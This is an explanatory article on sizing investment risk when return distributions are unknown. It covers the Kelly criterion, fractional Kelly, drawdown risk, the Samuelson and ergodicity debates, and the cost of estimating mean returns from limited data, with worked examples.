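# How to size investment risk when the distribution of returns is unknown

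## The sizing decision and the kinds of ignorance behind it

Investment sizing, or position sizing, means deciding how much of one's wealth to hold in a risky asset after choosing the asset. A saver does this when splitting money between a share index fund and a bank account, as does a hedge fund when deciding how much to borrow against a trade. For an investor who knows the probabilities of gain and loss, the standard answer since the 1950s has been the Kelly bet, the size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Investors in real markets do not know those probabilities. They may have a record of past returns, a few conflicting forecasts, or no basis for a forecast at all, and how much they should hold depends on which of these situations they are in.

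Most books on investing are about what to buy. *The Missing Billionaires* (Haghani and White, 2023) treats how much to buy as a separate decision, which can undo a good choice of assets if made badly. Haghani came to the subject through his experience as a partner in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that lost 90% of its capital in 1998. According to Elm Wealth (2025), the firm he later founded, the collapse also wiped out the partners' own investments.

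The excess return on an asset is its return minus the return on safe cash. A share fund that gains 9% in a year when cash pays 3% has an excess return of 6%. Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, which measures how far a typical year's return lies from the average. The Sharpe ratio is the mean excess return divided by the volatility, or the reward per unit of risk. Exposure is the amount held in the risky asset divided by the investor's wealth. An investor with $100,000 who puts $50,000 into shares and leaves the rest in cash has an exposure of 0.5. If the same investor instead borrows another $100,000 and holds $200,000 of shares, the exposure is 2. A drawdown is the fall in wealth from its highest past level, as a percentage of that level. A portfolio that goes from $100,000 to $130,000 and then to $91,000 is in a drawdown of 30%, although its owner has lost only 9% of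 the original money.

Each rule below gives an exposure for the same example asset, so the results can be compared. Based on 25 years of returns, the asset has an estimated mean excess return of 6% a year and an estimated volatility of 20%, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.3. If its returns follow a normal distribution with these values, the excess return will be between −14% and +26% in about two years out of three.

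### Why size matters apart from the choice of asset

Returns compound, so recovering from a loss takes a larger percentage gain than the loss itself. An investor who loses 50% needs a gain of 100% to break even, because the gain is earned on half as much money. In general, recovering from a loss of a fraction L takes a gain of L/(1 − L), which is 11% after a loss of 10%, 25% after 20%, and 900% after the 90% that Long-Term Capital Management lost. Doubling the exposure doubles each loss and more than doubles the gain needed to recover.

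Fluctuation alone also reduces returns. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on leveraged exchange-traded funds gives a two-day example. These funds hold an exposure of 2 or 3 to an index and restore it every day. An index at 1,000 falls 10% to 900 and then rises 10% to 990. A fund with an exposure of 2 also starts at 1,000, falls 20% to 800 and then rises 20% to 960. The fund doubled the index's return on each day but lost 4% over the two days, while the index lost 1%. A fall and a rise of the same fraction x leave 1 − x² of the money, so doubling the exposure quadruples the loss.

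The gap can become very wide over longer periods. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reported in *Regulatory Notice 09-31* that the Dow Jones U.S. Oil & Gas Index gained 2% between 1 December 2008 and 30 April 2009, while a fund seeking twice the index's daily return fell 6%. A joint warning from FINRA and the SEC reported that an index of American financial companies rose about 8% in the same months, while a fund seeking three times that index's daily return fell 53%. Smith (2026), in *SMCX Sank 67% in a Year While the Underlying Stock Rose 2%*, reports that shares in Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, rose 2% over the year to June 2026, while a fund that doubles their daily return lost 67%.

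Such losses can occur even when the investor guesses the direction correctly. Morningstar's *Record Demand, Recurring Pitfalls* (2026) compares two Hong Kong funds from May 2019 to June 2026, one with a daily exposure of 2 to the Hang Seng Index and one with a daily exposure of −2, which gains when the index falls. The index fell by 13%, but the first fund lost 47% and the second lost 73%. Costs explain part of these losses, since the largest funds of this kind in Hong Kong charge between 1.05% and 2% a year and pay for their derivatives on top. The daily reset can also work in the investor's favour. For example, two successive rises of 10% lift an index by 21% and the doubled fund by 44%, which is more than twice as much. These are cautionary examples picked from turbulent markets, so they show that a high exposure can lose money on a rising asset, but not how often it does.

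The effect of investment size is even harder to infer from lost fortunes. Haghani and White open with the Vanderbilt family, whose $100 million in 1877 was largely gone within 70 years, but the heirs' spending had as much to do with the loss as their investments did. The effect would be easier to see with an asset that has favourable odds and an investor who knows those odds.

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players that the coin had a 60% chance of heads and promised to pay out the final balance up to a cap, which was $250. In their simulations, a player who kept betting 10% to 20% of the balance on heads had a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the real players reached it. A third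 finished with less than they had started with, and 28% went bust. The average bet was a reasonable 15% of the balance, but players swung between betting too little and too much, and 18 of them bet everything on a single flip. Two thirds of the players also bet on tails at least once, so bet size was not the only mistake.

A favourable bet can lose money if the stake is too large. Suppose five flips bring three heads and two tails, the expected result for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking 20% of the balance on heads each time multiplies it by 1.2³ × 0.8² = 1.106, while staking 40% multiplies it by 1.4³ × 0.6² = 0.988. Haghani and Dewey calculate that over 300 flips with 180 heads, and without a cap, the 20% stake turns $25 into $10,504. The same calculation gives about $12 for the 40% stake. Yet the 40% stake has the larger expected gain per flip, 8% of the balance compared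 with 4%. The expected gain is an average over every possible run of the coin, and a few extremely lucky runs account for most of it. Someone who staked 40% for long enough would almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

The running example has the same property. The arithmetic is simpler if cash pays no interest and each year's return is either +26% or −14%, with equal probability, instead of following a bell curve. The mean is still 6% and the volatility is still 20%. One year of each at exposure 1 multiplies wealth by 1.26 × 0.86 = 1.084, a compound gain of 4.1% a year. At exposure 4, the same two years multiply wealth by 2.04 × 0.44 = 0.898, so the investor loses about 10% over two years even though the average return is 24% a year.

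These are realistic numbers for a stock market. The compound gain of 4.1% is close to the 4.3% a year by which global shares beat cash in the first 25 years of this century (UBS, *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025*, 2025). American shares did better over a longer period, returning 9.8% a year since 1900, against 3.4% for Treasury bills (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, 2026). Haghani and Dewey put the volatility of American shares at about 15% over fifty years, while the average across 20 other countries since 1900 is above 23% in Dimson and colleagues' data. The same data include several occasions on which shares and bonds lost more than 70% after inflation. Recovering from a 70% loss takes a gain of 233%.

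### Four states of knowledge

The players of the coin game knew the possible outcomes of their bets and the probability of each, but stock market investors cannot know the distribution of future returns, as Haghani and Dewey point out. Economists since Frank Knight in 1921 have separated risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, but this distinction is too coarse for choosing a size. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, distinguish five levels, from complete certainty to total ignorance, and use casinos to explain the middle ones. The division below borrows from theirs and has four parts, based on what the investor can put into a calculation.

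When the odds are known, the investor knows every possible outcome and its probability. The part-owner of an honest roulette table, for example, can work out the house's edge by counting the pockets on the wheel. Lo and Mueller think this situation bears little resemblance to financial markets. It matters because it is the only one in which an investor who has settled on a goal can find the right size by calculation alone.

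An investor with estimated parameters knows the type of distribution but must infer the numbers that fix its exact shape. A holder of an index fund is in this position if she assumes that each year's return is drawn from one unchanging bell curve and estimates the mean and volatility from past returns. In Lo and Mueller's analogy, the casino is still honest but does not post its odds, and a gambler can learn them as precisely as she likes by playing long enough. Learning takes an investor much longer, because 25 years of owning shares supply only 25 yearly returns, while the coin players each saw about 120 flips in half an hour.

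An investor may also have several candidate distributions and no grounds for ranking them. For example, a pension trustee's three advisers might each project the future return on shares from a different source (the record since 1900, the record since 2000 and today's prices) and reach different answers. In this case, the casino may be dishonest and may change its rules without notice. Lo and Mueller would have the gambler assign degrees of belief to the possibilities, but whether an investor can always do so is disputed.

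Finally, an investor may have no usable distribution, because the process behind the returns changes or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. Zeckhauser (2010), in *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable*, gives the example of backing a friend's new software, which might fail with the public and then succeed in a completely different application, and calls this condition ignorance. Even a broad stock market involves some ignorance over long periods. About 80% of the value of American listed companies in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct, according to Dimson and colleagues, and no investor then could have listed the industries that replaced them.

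Ignorance in this sense differs from the danger of a rare event. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025) uses "black swan" for something that people had not conceived to be possible before it happened, and distinguishes it from a hundred-year storm, which belongs to a well-understood distribution. An investor can allow for the storm by giving extreme returns more probability, but this helps little when the list of outcomes is itself wrong.

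Researchers disagree about how often investors face the last situation. Lo and Mueller consider total ignorance the exception. Zeckhauser thinks unknowable situations are widespread, and profitable because they frighten off competitors. He opens with the economist David Ricardo, who bought British government bonds four days before the Battle of Waterloo with no basis for computing the odds of the outcome. Zeckhauser relies heavily on famous winners such as Ricardo and Warren Buffett, who are weak evidence of how such bets turn out in general. Even after an event, people can disagree about how to classify it. Barth and Schreft class the COVID-19 pandemic as a black swan, but they cite other writers who thought it conceivable but unlikely, and one, Nassim Taleb, who thought something of the kind was certain. An investor can therefore be mistaken about which situation he is in, and the mistake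 may be costly. Lo and Mueller propose that when quantitative models in finance fail, it is almost always because their users apply the methods of one level of uncertainty to another.

The running example can fall under any of the four situations, depending on how far the investor can trust its 25 years of data. If 6% and 20% are the true values, the Kelly bet gives the exposure directly. If they are estimates from a stable process, she can shrink the Kelly bet to allow for estimation error, often by holding a fixed share of it, such as half (fractional Kelly). If the data are compatible with several distributions and she has no basis for ranking them, the worst-case rule selects the exposure whose worst result across those distributions is best. If the next 25 years may have little in common with the last, she needs a rule that uses no probabilities. In all four situations, she can limit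 losses by reducing exposure as her wealth approaches a floor, a level she refuses to fall below, or by cutting exposure once a drawdown reaches a certain depth.

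## The growth-optimal bet when the odds are known

The rule for known odds comes from communication theory. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, the Bell Labs researcher Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at the original odds. If the wire is perfect, he should stake all his money on every game. Kelly was interested in a noisy wire that sometimes reports the wrong winner. The gambler then has favourable odds but no certainty, and he must decide what share of his money to stake.

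### An even-money bet

An even-money bet pays a profit equal to the stake. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing. With Haghani and Dewey's coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, ten all-in bets on heads turn $1 into $6.19 on average but leave the gambler broke 99.4% of the time.

Suppose instead that he always stakes the same fraction f of what he has. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The order of wins and losses makes no difference, so after N bets with W wins and L losses he has (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L times his starting wealth. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and dividing by N gives the average growth per bet:

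(W/N) log(1 + f) + (L/N) log(1 − f)

If the chance of winning is p, the share of wins W/N settles towards p as the bets go on, by the law of large numbers. The growth rate therefore settles towards

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 2p − 1. This fraction is the Kelly bet. It is zero for a fair coin, all of wealth for a coin that is certain to win, and 20% of wealth for the 60% coin. With a 20% bet, wealth grows by about 2% per flip in the long run, half of its average gain of 4% per flip.

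Thorp, a mathematician who used Kelly's rule in blackjack and then in a hedge fund, gives the version for uneven payoffs in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006). If a win pays b times the stake, the Kelly bet, as a fraction of wealth, is the expected gain per dollar staked divided by b. A bet that pays 2 to 1 with a 40% chance of winning has an expected gain of 20 cents per dollar, the same as the 60% coin, but its Kelly bet is 10% of wealth because it loses more often.

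### A continuously traded asset

Shares have no fixed list of payoffs, and their owner can change the exposure at any time. Thorp handles this by cutting the year into n short periods. In each period the excess return is either m/n + s/√n or m/n − s/√n, with equal probability, which gives a mean of m and a volatility of s over the whole year. An investor with exposure f earns f times the excess return x on top of the interest on cash, and for small returns log(1 + fx) is very close to fx − f²x²/2. Averaged and added up over the year, fx comes to f × m and f²x²/2 comes to f² × s²/2. As the periods get shorter, the extra growth over cash approaches

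growth = f × mean − f² × variance/2

where the variance is the square of the volatility. The benefit of a larger exposure rises in proportion to f, but the cost of fluctuation rises with the square of f and eventually overtakes it. Growth peaks when the exposure equals the mean excess return divided by the variance.

For the running example, the Kelly bet is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. An investor with $100,000 borrows another $50,000 and holds $150,000 of the asset. The extra growth is 1.5 × 6% − 2.25 × 4%/2 = 9% − 4.5% = 4.5% a year. The maximum extra growth is always half the square of the Sharpe ratio, so an asset with twice the Sharpe ratio has four times the maximum extra growth. If the return arrives only once a year, as either +26% or −14%, the exact Kelly bet is slightly larger, at 1.65.

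The formula assumes that the investor can borrow at the cash rate and adjust the exposure continuously, and that prices never jump. Borrowing costs alone can greatly change the Kelly bet. Thorp takes rough figures for the S&P 500 index of large American companies (a mean return of 11%, volatility of 15% and cash at 6%) and gets a Kelly bet of 2.22, which drops to 1.33 if borrowing costs two percentage points more than cash pays. In the running example, the same two points would reduce the Kelly bet from 1.5 to 1, and the investor would not borrow. Jumps are also dangerous. When the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 23% on a single day in October 1987, an investor with an exposure of 1.5 would have lost 34.5%, and the exposure would have risen to 1.76 before any chance to sell.

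### The cost of the wrong size

An investor who bets c times the Kelly amount gets c(2 − c) of the maximum extra growth. An investor who bets half the Kelly amount therefore gets 75% of it, and one who bets double gets none. The table applies Thorp's formulas to the running example and includes a column for a true mean of only 3%.

| Exposure | Multiple of the Kelly bet | Extra growth a year, true mean 6% | Extra growth a year, true mean 3% | Chance that wealth ever halves, true mean 6% |
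|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4.5% | 0% | 50% |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.4% | −3.4% | 79% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | −9.0% | 100% |

An investor who believes the mean is 6% when the true mean is 3% will hold 1.5 times her wealth in the risky asset, double the correct Kelly bet of 0.75. Her portfolio will have a volatility of 30% a year and grow no faster than cash. Had she held half of her estimated Kelly bet, she would have held the correct amount. This kind of mistake is a large part of the case for fractional Kelly.

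In the continuous formula, the growth curve is a parabola, so two exposures at the same distance from the peak, such as 0.75 and 2.25, have the same growth. Writers on the Kelly bet usually warn that betting too much is worse than betting too little, and Thorp makes the point several times, but it is wrong as a claim about growth in this formula. The curve for the 60% coin is also nearly symmetric near its peak, with growth of 1.50% per flip for a stake of 10% and 1.47% for a stake of 30%.

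The warning is still good advice, for other reasons. Mistakes about the mean are often proportional. An investor who overestimates it by a factor of two holds twice the Kelly bet and loses all the extra growth, while one who underestimates it by a factor of two holds half the Kelly bet and loses only a quarter of it. Larger exposures also bring larger drawdowns. Exposures of 0.75 and 2.25 have the same growth, but wealth swings three times as widely at 2.25. And when returns arrive in discrete steps, the parabola is inaccurate far from the peak. The 60% coin has negative growth at any stake above about 39%, and at a stake of 100% a single tail loses everything. If the running example pays out once a year, an exposure of just over 7 loses everything in the first bad year.

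### The chance of a large loss

The Kelly bet can lead to large losses along the way even when the odds are exactly right. In the continuous model, the chance that wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting level is x. A Kelly investor therefore has a 50% chance of losing half the starting money at some point and a 10% chance of losing nine tenths of it. With half the Kelly bet, the chance is x³, so these risks fall to 12.5% and 0.1%.

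These figures come from a general result about a quantity that drifts upwards while it fluctuates. The logarithm of wealth grows at rate g with a yearly variance of f² × s², and the chance that wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is x raised to the power 2g/(f²s²). In the running example, at an exposure of 1.5, growth is 0.045 and the variance is 0.09, so the power is 1. At 0.75, growth is 0.03375 and the variance is 0.0225, so the power is 3. For a bet of c times the Kelly bet, the power is 2/c − 1. At double the Kelly bet the power is zero, so any loss short of total ruin is certain to happen eventually.

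The calculation compares the investor's wealth with an equal sum left in cash. If cash pays 3%, the chance that a Kelly investor's wealth ever falls to half the starting sum is lower, at about 31%. Most of the danger comes early. Over 25 years, the chance of a halving relative to cash is about 42% for an exposure of 1.5 and 9% for an exposure of 0.75.

Thorp reports that most of the gamblers and investors he has known strongly prefer half Kelly or something near it. A Kelly investor has a two in three chance of doubling the starting money before halving it, while for half Kelly the chance is eight in nine. Drawdowns of 50% are more common than halvings of the starting money, because a drawdown is measured from the highest value reached so far. An investor who keeps any fixed exposure for long enough will eventually have a drawdown of 50%, so a firm limit on drawdowns requires a rule that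 cuts exposure as losses mount.

### Whether growth is the right aim

The best-known argument for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run is mathematical. Kelly showed only that his gambler would eventually overtake, and stay ahead of, anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. Five years later, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* extended the comparison to strategies that change the stake as they go. He proved that, as the wealth target grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than the one that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. He also proved that the ratio of this strategy's wealth to that of any strategy that does not converge to it grows without limit.

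The Kelly bet's long-run advantage in these theorems can take an extremely long time to appear. Thorp considers a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which the Kelly bet is 2%. After 10,000 flips, a gambler who stakes 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 1% or 3%. In the running example, an investor with an exposure of 1.5 has a 65% chance of being ahead of one with 0.75 after 25 years, and needs about 480 years for a 95% chance. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reaches a similar conclusion for risky ventures and undiversified speculation, but finds that the log strategy can come close to dominating within a moderate number of plays when risk is low.

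The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorems but thought they had little to do with what an investor should want. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011) grants that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will almost surely beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But a strategy that comes out ahead in almost every case can still be the worse gamble for an investor who cares a great deal about how badly things go in the remaining cases.

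Economists describe such tastes with a utility function, which gives a value to each level of wealth, and assume the investor maximises its expected value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, and the investor chooses the Kelly bet. With utility −1/w, where w is wealth, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, so losses weigh more heavily. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes three investors Samuelson used to make the point in letters to the finance professor William Ziemba. Tom has the utility √w, Dick has log w and Harriet has −1/w. They can hold cash, which earns nothing, or an asset that either quadruples or loses three quarters of its value, with equal probability. Tom puts all his money into the asset, Dick puts in half and Harriet two ninths. None of them would change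 that fraction if the gamble were to be repeated a thousand times.

In the running example, Tom would choose an exposure of 3, Dick 1.5 and Harriet 0.75. Harriet would be indifferent between Dick's exposure and cash. At an exposure of 1.5, the expected value of 1/w relative to cash stays at exactly 1 however many years pass, because the rare bad histories count as much to her as all the good ones. She would be indifferent even though she knows that Dick will almost certainly be richer than a holder of cash after a thousand years.

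Ziemba favours Kelly betting and has used it himself, but he agrees with Samuelson on the logic and illustrates it with a simulation. A gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 runs, the Kelly gambler finished with a median of $17,269 and multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but ended the worst run with $18. With half Kelly, the median was $8,043, the money grew more than a hundredfold in only one run, and the worst result was $145. The Kelly gambler finished without a profit in 13% of the runs, compared with 4.6% for half Kelly. Which strategy is better depends on how much the gambler minds the bad runs.

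In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain why such investors still choose different exposures over a longer horizon (this is Larry Samuelson, another economist). They study investors whose attitude to a given percentage gain or loss does not depend on their wealth, a group that includes Tom, Dick and Harriet. Over a long horizon, such an investor behaves like a Kelly bettor with distorted odds. Harriet's exposure of 0.75 is the Kelly bet for a mean excess return of 3%. If the true mean is 6%, the average excess return has about a 7% chance of being 3% or less over a century, and about a 0.1% chance over four centuries. Such low averages become rarer as the horizon lengthens, but they continue to determine what she holds. Tom instead bets as if good years will be unusually common. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people ought to care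 so much about unlikely events, but readers who find it absurd will find the Kelly bet more appealing.

Kelly argued that his gambler maximises the logarithm because logarithms of returns add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to sums, not because of the value he places on money. He accepted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the answer depends on how the gambler values being broke or having a fortune. He also accepted that reinvestment is essential. If the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and he may not reinvest his winnings, he should bet the whole dollar each time on the event with the highest expected gain. Kelly and Samuelson therefore have little to disagree about when the horizon is finite.

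Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, stated the disagreement between the two sides more exactly. Ziemba reports that Markowitz showed the Kelly rule is best in the long run if the investor's utility depends on the growth rate achieved, but not if it depends on final wealth (unless utility is logarithmic). In the running example, with an exposure of 1.5, the range that covers about two thirds of outcomes for yearly extra growth is −1.5% to 10.5% over 25 years, and narrows to 1.5% to 7.5% over a century. The corresponding range for final wealth, as a multiple of what cash would have produced, widens from between 0.69 and 13.8 to between 4.5 and about 1,800. The effect of luck on final wealth therefore grows with time, even as luck averages out in the growth rate, and an investor who plans to spend the money has reason to focus on final wealth.

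A newer reply comes from ergodicity economics, an approach associated with the physicist Ole Peters. A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel copies at one moment equals the average over time for a single copy. Compounding wealth is not ergodic. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, gives the example of an asset with a mean return of 5% and a volatility of 45%. Wealth grows at 5% a year when averaged over all possible histories, but shrinks at about 5% a year in any single history followed for long enough. In the running example, wealth at an exposure of 3 grows at 18% a year above cash when averaged over all histories, but its long-run growth in any one history is zero. Peters argues that the growth rate over time is the one that matters, because an investor lives through only one history, and that maximizing it leads to the Kelly bet without any assumption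 about utility.

In this paper Peters treats the result as a starting point that personal attitudes to risk can still improve on. He took a stronger position in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), where he argued that the logarithm is "not a utility at all" and that any other utility function gives advice that conflicts with the time perspective. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) presents ergodicity economics as a model of behaviour, in which people maximise the growth of their wealth over long periods. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) treats ergodicity economics as a prescription to maximise the geometric growth rate.

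As a prescription, it does not answer Samuelson. The distinction between the two averages is correct, and it is a good argument against maximising expected wealth, but Samuelson did not recommend that. Harriet also lives through only one history, which is finite, and she does not know which it will be. At an exposure of 1.5, she has a 23% chance of ending up behind cash even after 25 years. The time average is the rate at which her growth will settle if she can wait indefinitely, but it does not determine how much risk she should accept on the way.

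In practice, the dispute is mostly about how far below the Kelly bet to go. An exposure above 1.5 suits only an investor like Tom, who accepts more risk than logarithmic utility implies, and Haghani and Dewey think even logarithmic utility implies a higher tolerance for risk than most people have. For most investors, the Kelly bet is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a target.

### How people bet when they know the odds

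Ziemba thinks Samuelson's criticism partly explains why most finance academics and professionals do not recommend Kelly strategies. Haghani and Dewey suspect the same. They found no mention of the Kelly bet in the syllabuses of introductory finance and trading courses at five leading American business schools. Only five of the 61 players in their coin game said they had heard of the Kelly bet. One of them barely doubled his money, and another had only broken even after about 100 flips.

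The average payout was $91 on a starting balance of $25, although a player who consistently staked between 10% and 20% of the balance on heads could expect just under $240. The 28% who went bust finished with less than $2, the 21% counted as reaching the $250 cap finished with at least $200, and the remaining 51% averaged $75. In simulations, a player who always bet on heads had only about a 70% chance of reaching the cap with a constant stake of 5% or 40%, compared with 95% for stakes in the recommended range.

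Quite a few players thought they should raise the stake after a loss, whereas betting a constant fraction means lowering it. Others bet a small fixed amount to avoid going broke, and so gave up most of the growth. The players' betting did not improve as the game went on. Nearly half of them bet on tails more than five times, and the 13 who did so most often were more likely to do it just after a run of heads. Disbelief in the stated odds explains little of this, since three quarters of those who answered a question about it afterwards said they believed the coin favoured heads.

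The Kelly bet is an imperfect standard for judging these players because the cap limited what they could win, and they learned its size only when a bet would take them up to it. For most of them, $25 was also a tiny part of their wealth, which would justify bolder betting than the Kelly rule recommends. But neither point justifies betting on tails, and even a player who cared only about expected dollars would have done better betting a steady 10% to 20% than staking everything on one flip. The players were few and mostly trained in finance, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other people. They should have found the game easier than most people would, and they knew the odds, which no investor in shares does.

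## What past returns can tell an investor

An investor in shares usually has to estimate the two inputs to the Kelly bet, the mean excess return and the volatility, from past returns. Past returns give a good estimate of the volatility but a very poor one of the mean.

### Why the mean is hard to estimate

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, explained the difference. Suppose the true mean and volatility never change and yearly returns are independent. The average of T yearly returns then has a standard error equal to the volatility divided by √T. In the running example this is 20%/√25 = 4%, so the 95% interval for the mean runs from about −1.8% to 13.8%. The Kelly bet is −0.46 at the bottom of this interval, which means betting against the asset, and 3.46 at the top.

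Looking at prices more often does not narrow the interval. The average annual logarithmic return over 25 years is the logarithm of the ratio of the final value to the starting value, divided by 25, so the prices in between do not affect it. Only a longer record narrows the interval, and it does so slowly. In the running example, reducing the standard error to 2% takes 100 years of returns, and reducing it to 1% takes 400.

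Estimates of volatility, unlike estimates of the mean, improve when returns are measured more often, because each extra observation supplies another fluctuation. With n returns, the standard error of the estimated variance is roughly √(2/n) times the variance. That is 28% of the variance for 25 yearly returns and 8% for the 300 monthly returns from the same years. Merton calculated that the standard error with yearly data is about nineteen times as large as with daily data. He concluded that daily returns can give a reasonably accurate variance, but that estimates of the mean taken directly from the same sample are "almost useless".

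Very frequent sampling can bias even estimates of volatility. Some shares in an index last traded well before the market closed, so the index reacts partly a day late and its daily changes understate its volatility. Merton estimated that the raw daily changes in his index of New York shares captured only about 59% of the true variance between 1962 and 1978, and he corrected for this.

Merton's own estimates show how little half a century of returns reveals about the mean. Using data from 1926 to 1978, he compared three models, in which the market's expected excess return was proportional to its variance, proportional to its volatility, or constant. The average expected excess returns were 8.3%, 12.0% and 10.4% a year, respectively, and he thought the data were unlikely to reject any of the models. Dropping three good years from a 16-year sample lowered the ordinary estimate for the constant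 model by 44%. Merton recommended ruling out negative expected excess returns, since investors who dislike risk would not hold the market for less than the return on cash. That is sensible, but in the running example it only removes the part of the interval below zero.

### The cost of betting on the estimate

An investor who treats the estimate as the truth will usually hold the wrong amount. The average cost of this has a simple formula. Let m be the true mean, s the volatility, which she knows, and m̂ her estimate of the mean. The Kelly bet is m/s², and an exposure of f falls short of the maximum growth rate by

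(s²/2) × (f − m/s²)²

She holds m̂/s², so her exposure is wrong by (m̂ − m)/s². The average squared error in m̂ is s²/T, which makes the average squared error in her exposure 1/(s²T). Multiplying this by s²/2 gives

expected loss of growth = 1/(2T)

Volatility cancels out of the loss caused by having to estimate an asset's mean return. The mean of a more volatile asset is harder to estimate, and each mistake in exposure does more harm, but the investor also holds less of the asset, so a given error in the mean changes her exposure by less.

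An investor who estimates the mean return from 25 years of data loses an average of 2 percentage points of growth a year to estimation error. If the true mean is 6%, she keeps an average of 2.5 of the 4.5 points available. Her average gain falls to zero when the number of years of data equals 1 divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is about 11 years here. If the true mean is only 3%, she needs about 44 years of data to break even, so with 25 years she should expect to do worse than cash.

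| Years of data | Standard error of the mean | Expected loss of growth a year | Expected extra growth, true mean 6% | Expected extra growth, true mean 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −3.9% |
| 25 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | −0.9% |
| 50 | 2.8% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 1.0% |

These are averages over all the records that a given true mean could have produced, and a few very misleading records cause much of the loss. For 25-year records, the loss is below 0.9 points half the time, but above 7.7 points one time in twenty. If the true mean is 6%, her long-run growth has a 13% chance of being lower than that of cash. This happens when the record's average is above 12%, and she holds more than twice the Kelly bet, or when it is below zero, and she bets against an asset with a positive true mean.

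*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) solves the equivalent problem for even-money bets, for a gambler who bets only when the estimated odds are favourable. By the same calculation, refusing to bet against the asset in the running example raises expected growth from 2.5 to 2.7 points. The 1/(2T) cost also holds approximately for coin flips, with T as the number of flips. Someone who had to learn the odds of Haghani and Dewey's 60% coin by watching it would reach the break-even point after about 24 flips, which takes about six minutes at the speed of their game.

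### Estimating many assets at once

Adding assets makes the problem worse, because each has a mean to estimate. *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kan and Zhou, 2005) shows that for N assets with known volatilities and correlations, the expected loss is N/(2γT), where γ is the investor's risk aversion. Setting γ = 1 gives the growth formula used above. With ten assets and 25 years of data, a Kelly investor's expected loss is 20 points a year. She would do better in cash unless the best combination of the ten had a Sharpe ratio above √(10/25) = 0.63, more than double that of the running example.

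Kan and Zhou also give an exact formula for an investor who has to estimate the volatilities and correlations as well, assuming normally distributed returns. For the single asset in the running example, the total cost is 2.1 points a year with monthly returns and 3.5 points with yearly returns. More frequent sampling therefore helps, but it cannot remove the 2 points that come from estimating the mean. In one of their examples, with ten assets and a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 a month (about 0.7 a year), the investor needs 296 months of data before the estimated portfolio can be expected to beat cash.

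In 1993, Chopra and Ziemba used ten shares from the Dow Jones index to compare the damage from errors in estimated means, variances and covariances. Errors in the means did more than ten times as much damage as errors of similar size in the variances, and more than twenty times as much as errors in the covariances. The ratio of means to variances depends on the investor's risk aversion, and *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) puts it at about ten for moderate risk aversion. It also depends on having several assets to choose from. With one asset, overestimating the mean by 10% raises the Kelly bet by about as much as underestimating the variance by 9%. The mean is still the main problem in the running example, because its standard error is 67% of the estimate, compared with 8% for the variance.

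Kan and Zhou warn against ignoring errors in the estimated variances and covariances when there are many assets and little data. In their example with ten assets and 60 months of returns, these errors and the errors in the estimated means magnify each other, and this interaction causes almost as much loss as the errors in the means alone.

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) illustrates why errors in estimated mean returns are so damaging when assets are similar. In its example, two assets each have a true mean of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first mean at 9%, the standard calculation recommends putting 635% of the portfolio into the first asset and −535% into the second. In the paper's real data, the recommended weight on a world share index ranged from −148,195% to +116,828%.

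### The evidence for equal weights

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel and colleagues, 2009) compares fourteen methods of choosing a portfolio with splitting the money equally among the assets. Each method used the previous 120 months of returns, and several were designed to reduce estimation error. None was consistently better than equal weights across seven datasets. The paper reports that the standard mean-variance method and its extensions would need around 3,000 months of data to outperform equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

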